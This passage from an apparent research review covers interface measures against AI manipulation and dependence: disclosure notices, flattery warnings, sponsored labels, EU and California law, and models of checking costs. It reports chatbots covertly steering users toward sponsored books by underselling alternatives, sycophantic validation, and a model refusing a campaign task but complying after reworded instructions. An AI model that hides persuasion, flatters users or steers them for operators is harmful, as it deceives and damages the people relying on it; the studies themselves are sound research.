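In DISARM, the chatbot planned which tactic and aim to use before each reply, and the interface read that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. A manipulative company would be unlikely to share such a plan, so the team also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone. They compared its judgements on 100 replies with those of two human annotators, using a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored between 0.010 and 0.106. The two humans agreed with each other only moderately, scoring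 between 0.352 and 0.486. Better software would therefore not solve the whole problem, because people often disagree about which tactic, if any, a sentence contains.

Users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and showed no resistance at all in 40.5%. These figures make users look more passive than they were, because perhaps a third of the messages came before the notice. The researchers still worry that an interface like this could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. They suggest giving users a clear way out of the conversation. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study can't show how many would have left.

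### Warnings about flattery

A sycophantic assistant may have no hidden sponsor or position to disclose, but a notice can still warn users about its flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a warning helps. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Cheng and colleagues had earlier found, in a study published in *Science*, that such a chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict.

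Three groups saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation, and a fourth saw none. One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another disclosed that the chatbot was an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also included a warning that this behavior had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

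The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
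| The same, with the harms | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Only the two drops in trust are clearly larger than chance would explain. The two flattery warnings also made people see the chatbot as less objective and made them less likely to want to use it again. But people felt just as understood and validated by it as before, and the warnings did not reliably change what they thought about the conflict.

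The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. All the effects were small, including those on trust. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. With the strongest warning, the plausible range for the change in people's belief that they were in the right runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a useful reduction is still possible. The range for their intention to repair the conflict stops at a rise of 0.09, which rules out a useful increase.

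Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, and the researchers asked about the conflict only afterwards. So the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced these participants, or what share of that influence a warning would have had to remove.

### "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chat

Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to steer users. Google began showing ads in its AI search summaries in 2024, and OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort".

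An advert can appear separately from the answer, or the model can work it into the advice. Models seem to do the latter with little prompting. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes research by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how chatbots that promote sponsored products affect people's choices. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books were designated "sponsored". Some participants used a search page and others used one of five chatbots. One chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Another had the same instructions, but the researchers warned participants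 beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of those books. A third was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, participants could name the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
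|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first in the chat made little difference. Having the model persuade people to choose sponsored books more than doubled the share who did, and the warning and labels reduced that effect only slightly, if at all.

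The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% in the share of participants choosing a sponsored book could be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about one. The team also recruited the group that saw the labels two weeks after the group that didn't, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment. But even if the labels had reduced the share by 12 points, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

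The models steered people largely by making the alternatives look worse. They added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. A label on the promoted book does not reveal this. For the woman with the sore back, a "Sponsored" label beside a costly painkiller would not show that the assistant had exaggerated the dangers of ibuprofen. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

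The stakes in this experiment were low. Participants could take a dollar instead of the book. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have regretted the choice. People might pay more attention to a label when spending their own money on something expensive. But a real advertiser would match products to customers and could be more persuasive than a model promoting random books.

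There is little other evidence on labels inside chatbot answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects people's preferences about where an advert should appear in an answer, with and without a "Sponsored" label. These preferences can help designers find a format that people tolerate, but people may well prefer a format that steers their choices.

### Why some notices worked and others didn't

The four experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but together they make some explanations more likely than others.

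| Experiment | What the notice revealed | When people saw it | Influence without and with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The aim, the position, the method and the order to hide the aim | Before and throughout the chat | 12.6 and 6.3 points |
| *DISARM* | Each tactic and the aim behind it | From the third reply | 15.3 and 3.3 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A general tendency to agree | Throughout the chat | No clear change |
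| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | Before and throughout the chat | 61.2% and 55.5%, possibly chance |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their warnings may have been too general to feel personally relevant, since people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The wording of the banners gives this some support, because the chatbot had firm instructions to take the user's side but users saw only a warning that it "may" do so. The study did not test the closest equivalent to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, which would have been "This chatbot has been told to say you were right". That wording would be inaccurate for most real assistants anyway, because their sycophancy usually comes from training, not from an instruction that a company could quote.

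Being specific isn't enough, since the unsuccessful label in the book experiment marked every promoted item. Salvi and colleagues hypothesize that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot was arguing. The two successful notices described the chatbot's methods. A notice may therefore have to reveal both how an assistant is influencing people and toward what goal, but this is an inference from comparing the studies, and neither successful study tested the parts of its notice separately.

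The subject of the conversation may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that misinformation concerns a claim about the world, while flattery concerns people's view of themselves. They cite earlier research in which flattery kept influencing people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling their warnings did not change. This could explain why a warning about flattery is weak, but it doesn't explain the book experiment, because choosing a novel hardly affects how people see themselves.

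They also suggest that a warning makes people falsely believe they understand the system, and so rely on it more. The British experiment is evidence against this as a general explanation, because the people who had read the chatbot's actual instructions changed their minds the least, even though they had the most reason to feel they understood it.

Repetition does not explain the pattern either, since the flattery warning stayed on screen for the whole conversation and still had little effect. DISARM, by contrast, added new information whenever the chatbot used another tactic. None of the experiments lasted longer than one session, and both successful teams caution that people may stop paying attention to such notices over time. In early interviews about DISARM, participants found repeated warnings burdensome, so the final version interrupts users only once.

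The way the researchers measured influence may also explain part of the difference, though none of the four papers tests this. In the two successful experiments, people reported their own beliefs after a notice told them that the chatbot was trying to change those beliefs. Some may have understated the change so as not to seem gullible. The book experiment recorded people's choices, which are harder to adjust in this way. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on self-reports and found no clear change, so a wish to look independent can't fully explain the difference.

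### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out its four duties. With some exceptions, mainly for law enforcement, they are:

- Companies that provide a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
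- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people concerned.
- Organisations must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

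The chatbot notice must be clear and appear by the start of the first interaction, but companies can choose its form. They don't need a notice if it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and that companies should interpret this exception narrowly. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

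One stated purpose of these duties is to reduce manipulation at scale. Telling people they are dealing with an AI prevents one kind of deception, a machine passing for a person. That could matter a great deal on the telephone or in a social media message, but it matters less in an ordinary chat window, where nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew without a label that they were talking to an AI.

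None of the four duties requires a company to disclose what its chatbot is meant to achieve, who is paying for it, or what instructions it follows. Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Persuading someone to choose a slightly worse novel would probably fall well short of that threshold.

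Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend building on a different European law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political adverts to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but under the same approach a campaign's chatbot would state whom it represents and what it is meant to make people believe.

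### Who would make a manipulative operator disclose honestly?

In both successful experiments, the researchers controlled the chatbot and the notice. In real use, the company or campaign running the chatbot would usually write the notice and would have good reasons to leave things out. The statement of purpose in the British experiment halved the chatbot's effect, and it also made people think worse of the campaign's methods and support stronger penalties against it. If disclosure were voluntary, only the candid campaigns would face these consequences. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them.

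The company that supplies the model is well placed to check for secret persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot's instructions passed through OpenAI's servers, as they do for any business that uses the company's models this way. A supplier could search for instructions to persuade people secretly and either refuse them or add a notice. But refusals by the model itself are a weak safeguard. In trial runs, GPT-5.6 Terra declined to campaign for a flat tax five times out of ten, but it complied every time after the researchers slightly softened the wording of the policy. A campaign could also avoid a supplier's checks by running a downloadable model on its own computers, and a supplier that sells the adverts would be checking itself.

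An outside auditor is more likely than a user to detect hidden steering, because the auditor can compare many conversations. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. When they were instructed to hide the persuasion, the gap was still 29 words. A user who sees a handful of recommendations could easily miss this, but an auditor with a list of the sponsored products could measure it over thousands of chats. A law or contract would have to give the auditor access to that list. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of both the instructions and the model's behaviour.

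They also propose keeping the part of the system that recommends products separate from commercial aims, or restricting the persuasive techniques a shopping assistant may use. These rules would not depend on users noticing a label or knowing how to respond to it, though someone would still have to check that companies followed them.

Users can do a little to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a comparison table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table probably makes it harder to undersell the alternatives, because every option gets the same columns. But the user has to think to ask for one, and in the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the undisclosed persuasive chatbots noticed any bias.

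## Do any of these choices reduce unhealthy dependence?

A notice can protect someone from manipulation during one chat, but unhealthy dependence builds up over weeks or months, and no study appears to have tested whether source displays, confidence signals or memory controls reduce it over that time. The most promising change to the interface is to show learners how much of the work they are handing to the assistant, though the evidence for it comes from practice at a single skill. Researchers know more about what causes emotional dependence than about how to reduce it.

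### Two kinds of dependence

An emotionally dependent person relies on an assistant for comfort or company, feels distress without it, and may see less of other people. Someone who depends on it for thinking loses skills through lack of practice, or accepts answers without examining them. The woman with the sore back could easily have only the second problem. If she asks the assistant about every medicine, she may never learn which painkillers to avoid, even if she feels no attachment to it.

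Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence with questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people how distressed they felt when separated from a chatbot and how much they needed it. It measured loneliness, contact with other people and compulsive use separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) added a test of behaviour. After a month of chats, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, although some may have done so only out of politeness.

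Dependence on an assistant for thinking is easier to test. Researchers take the assistant away and give people new problems. They measure skill by the share of problems people solve, and how readily people give up by the share they skip.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) points out that most questionnaires adapt ideas from addiction research and usually put different forms of reliance on one scale. A person who uses an assistant heavily to save time may then score the same as one who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12, a newer scale with twelve questions, has separate halves. One includes "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and the other "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". A high score on either half still doesn't prove harm. *Always Want to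 Use it for Everything* (2026) found a mismatch between existing scales and how dependent young adults said they were, so the scales may also miss what users mean by dependence.

Heavy use alone doesn't show whether someone's dependence is healthy or unhealthy. A programmer may use an assistant all day for work she could do herself, while someone else asks it one question a day because he can no longer decide alone. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

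Severe cases seem to be rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the estimate is based on what people write, it would miss someone who has drifted away from their friends without mentioning it.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

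Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 out of 5. At the end, people who had used either voice scored slightly lower than people who had typed, once the researchers adjusted for time spent. But people spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with more dependence. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any harm a voice might do by increasing use.

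In the trial reported in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants also said at the start and the end whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

| Daily topic | Preference for a person | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

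People assigned personal topics shifted most towards preferring to confide in the AI, yet they scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than people who chose their own topics. This suggests that someone can come to prefer confiding in an assistant without feeling distressed when it is gone, a change that a scale based on distress would miss. However, these are stated preferences, and the trial didn't track whom people confided in afterwards.

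Kirk and colleagues varied the assistant's manner instead. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friend-like. The friend-like versions were more engaging by 11 points out of 100 at first, but only by 4 points by the twentieth session. People using them also felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that the friend-like versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them in place of the cold ones. The friend-like versions lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold ones just after a chat, but after a month the researchers found no benefit for loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

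### Flattery and time with other people

A flattering assistant might draw people back even if it advises them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, and in the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those with the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

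"Dependence" in the paper's title refers to that inclination. People reported it after a single conversation, so it shows that flattery is attractive, which is one part of dependence.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

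People in the flattering group did not spend less time with others, however. The researchers' analysis suggests that their satisfaction fell because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. The neutral group rated humans 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on feeling understood, while the flattering group rated them only 0.13 points higher. The dilemmas involved actions that might be unwise, so flattery could have had more effect than it would in an ordinary week of questions about recipes and spreadsheets.

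Using AI assistants may reduce time spent with other people, even when the use is mostly practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks for some participants and one day for the rest. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an assistant.

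People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger falls in loneliness when they stopped using AI, but the number of minutes a person usually spent with AI each day did not predict how much they benefited.

The result needs some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who felt they needed it most. The dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), though a reanalysis that accounted for this gave similar estimates. The experiment also removed the assistant altogether, so it doesn't show which feature to change.

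### Losing practice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people practised fraction problems with or without GPT-5 for part of a 15-minute session. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| How people had practised | Solved | Skipped |
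|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 77% | 7% |
| With AI available | 71% | 10% |
| – mainly asked it for answers | 65% | 13% |
| – asked it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| – did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The drop from 77% to 71% comes from the randomised comparison. The overall difference in skipping could be due to chance, although the first experiment found a clearer difference. The last three rows compare people by how they chose to use the assistant. Those who ignored it did better than those who never had it, which suggests that the more capable or determined people chose to work alone. Hints may therefore look more protective here than they are.

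A few minutes of fraction problems don't establish a lasting loss of skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a four-week study from 2025, people judged the truth of information before, during and after AI support. Their accuracy on new items without the AI, measured just after they had used it, fell steadily from week to week.

### Making people think first

One remedy is to interrupt people's habit of accepting the assistant's answer. An interface can ask them to commit to their own answer first, or make them wait to see the assistant's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea began with practices such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

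*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three versions of it failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its own review that users also tend to dislike the versions that work best.

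These findings are about accepting wrong answers during a task. They don't show whether people keep more of their own skill if, for several months, they have to answer before seeing the assistant's answer. That seems plausible, because committing to an answer is a form of practice, but people could also learn to type anything to get past the question. The method also doesn't address people who use the assistant for company.

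### Hints and feedback on one's own use

Another approach is to withhold the finished answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that tend to ask guiding questions instead. The best-known test is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school students practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in the later exam than students without AI. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Against Deskilling* that a version that gave hints prevented this loss, while Liu and colleagues say it only partly reduced the harm.

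Giving students hints instead of answers has drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more. Students can also open an unrestricted assistant in another window.

In their own experiment, 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full solution only on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached with general guidance or no help, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution. Everyone then took a test without AI.

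The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full solution (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a right answer in the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Someone who would otherwise solve 60% of the test problems would solve about 69% with the feedback. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

This is the closest thing to a test of a usage summary, but besides reporting a number, it told people what their requests implied and asked them to think about it. A bare count of messages or minutes might not work as well. People practising for a test also have a reason to want the skill, while someone who asks an assistant to fill in a tax form may read the same feedback and carry on.

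There is weaker evidence that making help more expensive reduces unhealthy dependence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for less help when it cost them more. From the first phase to the last, scores rose by 1.66 points with expensive help, 1.32 with cheap help and 1.95 with no AI. These differences could easily be due to chance, including the largest one, between cheap help and no AI.

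### Break reminders and California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a law usually known as SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

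An earlier draft of the law would have required the "not human" notice for every user, at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law requires this notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

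No one appears to have tested these three-hour reminders in a trial, and there is reason to doubt that they would reduce dependence much. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over conversations of five to ten minutes. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Both trials studied adults, and some teenagers surely chat for much longer, but a three-hour threshold would miss a habit of short daily chats.

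Most people already know the other half of the reminder, that the assistant is not human. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion, knew it was not human, and still grieved when an update made it colder. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice had about the same effect whether people believed it came from an AI or a person.

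The law won't produce much evidence on this question either. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report anything about breaks or time spent.

Shi and colleagues object that the law deals with single interactions, while preferences shift gradually. They also want it to clearly cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They propose a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, prompts to share the problem with a friend, and a limit on how much an assistant remembers from emotional chats. These proposals follow from the shift in preferences that the paper reports, but the paper cites no trial of any of them.

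### Could transparency make dependence worse?

Displayed sources can raise trust even when nobody opens them. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more also ended up more emotionally dependent on it. Links might therefore deepen dependence, but the trial result is only a correlation, and dependence may just as well produce trust. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, so adding reputable links to a flattering answer might make it more harmful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

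Transparency could also reduce dependence. Links give people a reason to leave the assistant and read something else, and in the medical experiment described earlier, an admission of doubt led some people to search for themselves. The warnings about flattery made people slightly less inclined to return to the chatbot. These are all reactions within one session, so they don't show what people do after months of seeing the same links and warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that future research test transparency about an assistant's style, prompts to reflect and warnings about consequences. They doubt that users' choices will be enough, because 54.6% of the people who tried all three of their chatbots wanted to continue with the flattering one.

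Memory could also increase dependence by making it harder to switch assistants, since someone who has spent a year correcting what an assistant knows about them would have to start again elsewhere. Better controls could make switching harder still, because people may put more effort into a memory they can edit. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support companion that retained their corrections. Over 14 days, participants rated its guidance as increasingly helpful but didn't reliably use it more often. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether editable memory increases dependence.

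The best experimental evidence suggests that memory has little effect on attachment. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some models access to a user's earlier chats. People rated these models' memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for models without access, and saw them as slightly more of a friend. But memory had mostly no effect on attachment. In the three-week experiment on flattery, people felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot forgot everything between conversations. Turning memory off may therefore do little to help someone attached to an assistant's warmth.

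Neither experiment let people see, edit or delete what the assistant remembered, and neither lasted longer than a month. Long-standing ChatGPT users benefited more from stopping, which might reflect what ChatGPT had stored about them but might equally reflect years of habit. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign people to editable memory, hidden memory or no memory, then measure months later how easily each group could do without the assistant.

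## What do these choices cost in time and usefulness?

Even if these displays work, they take time and attention to use. Checking every answer can take more time than the errors would waste, so a source or confidence signal has to make checking faster or show people which answers to check. Turning memory off seems to make an assistant slightly less useful in most chats and much less useful in a few. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid slowing users down, though some of their arguments for convenience are good.

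### When checking pays

Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 questions and five of the answers are wrong. They lose 60 minutes to each error they miss. Checking an answer takes four minutes and always finds any error.

| What the person checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Everything | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 20 flagged answers, 4 of them wrong | 80 | 60 | 140 |
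| 20 answers flagged at random, 1 of them wrong | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Everything, with the source passage shown (1 minute each) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The 20 well-chosen answers, with the passage shown | 20 | 60 | 80 |

In this case, checking every source is worse than checking none, so people who rarely open links may not be lazy. Accurately flagging doubtful claims more than halves the total loss from checking and uncaught errors, but flagging claims at random is worse than flagging none. Showing the source passage helps even more than accurate flags.

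A check is worth making when:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of the error > time the check takes

If a check takes four minutes and an error wastes 60, checking saves time only when the chance that an answer is wrong exceeds 6.7%. That chance is 5% for the average answer and 20% for answers marked by a good flag. A less accurate flag would still help. If only two of the 20 flagged answers were wrong, the total would be 260 minutes, which is still less than with no checks. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to use confidence signals in much this way, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

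### What changes the result

The consequences of an error matter most. If each error wasted 600 minutes, checking everything would still take 400 minutes, but checking only the well-flagged answers would take 680 in total, because one error would get through. A flag that saves time on recipes could therefore do harm on medicines if people assume that unflagged answers don't need checking. The woman with the sore back should check the advice about ibuprofen whether or not the assistant flags it. However, only 38.9% of people in the survey by Warren and colleagues named high stakes as a reason for double-checking.

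People checking answers also miss errors and reject right answers. In the Australian experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw source passages accepted about 19% of the wrong answers and rejected about 16% of the right ones. At those rates, someone checking all 100 answers would miss about one error and reject about 15 right answers. If each wrongly rejected answer wasted ten minutes, the total would rise from 100 minutes to about 309, slightly more than with no checks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 30% of the experiment's answers were wrong and people may have been unusually suspicious.

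Some checks take longer than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that a quick look finds obvious errors, but finding deeper ones may require redoing the work or asking an expert. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that slow connections, paywalls, expensive mobile data and a lack of local sources make checking harder for some people. If a check takes ten minutes instead of four, the well-flagged answers are still worth checking, but the total rises from 140 minutes to 260. People facing these obstacles would gain the most from a source passage shown within the answer.

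The saving also grows with the number of users, because a company has to build the display only once. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers, where every reader who wants to verify a result has to repeat the check.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops a fuller model in which people choose how long to check and longer checks find more errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, someone who checks for the best length of time is left with an undetected error in about 0.85% of tasks, whatever the assistant's error rate. A more accurate assistant saves them time because they check less, but it doesn't reduce undetected errors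 until its error rate falls below 0.85% and they stop checking. Faster checks reduce both undetected errors and total time.

The model also suggests that a confidence signal that is too high does more damage than one that is too low by the same factor. Someone who thinks the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted (assuming a true error rate above about 8.5%). Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

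Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts when told that 3% of drafts were wrong, and in none when told the true rate of 30%.

Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if an error took less than about 47 minutes to undo.

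Reviewing an assistant's work reduces the time it saves, even when the work is perfect. On a set of professional tasks compiled by OpenAI, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to write one. Lijo calculates that the review alone limits the gain to 3.6 times the expert's speed, far below OpenAI's "roughly 100x", which counts only the model's time.

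### What memory adds

OpenAI runs its own tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with changes such as the end of a trip. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* lists the scores. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, so the newest system still fails to recall about one fact in six. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

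The scores only compare versions of memory with each other. OpenAI uses examples to compare having memory with having none. In one, a user asks what they need to buy to control the flash on their underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it uses stored details of the user's camera, housing and lights to name a part that fits. OpenAI picked the example, but the benefit will be familiar to anyone who has had to look up their own equipment before asking a question.

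Independent tests of recall give broadly similar results. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems on LongMemEval, a widely used test, though its questions differ from OpenAI's. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), GPT-5.4's average score on 300 questions about long conversations fell from 0.628 to 0.417 when the researchers removed its memory. Most such questions are about something said earlier, so memory would almost certainly help.

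Ordinary conversation is a harder test of whether people benefit. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people talked to an AI diary companion in 1,872 sessions over four months. The companion always had a summary of earlier conversations, and in most sessions it also had some or all of the original text. The set-ups scored between 19.7% and 70.1% on standard recall tests, but users were about equally satisfied with all of them.

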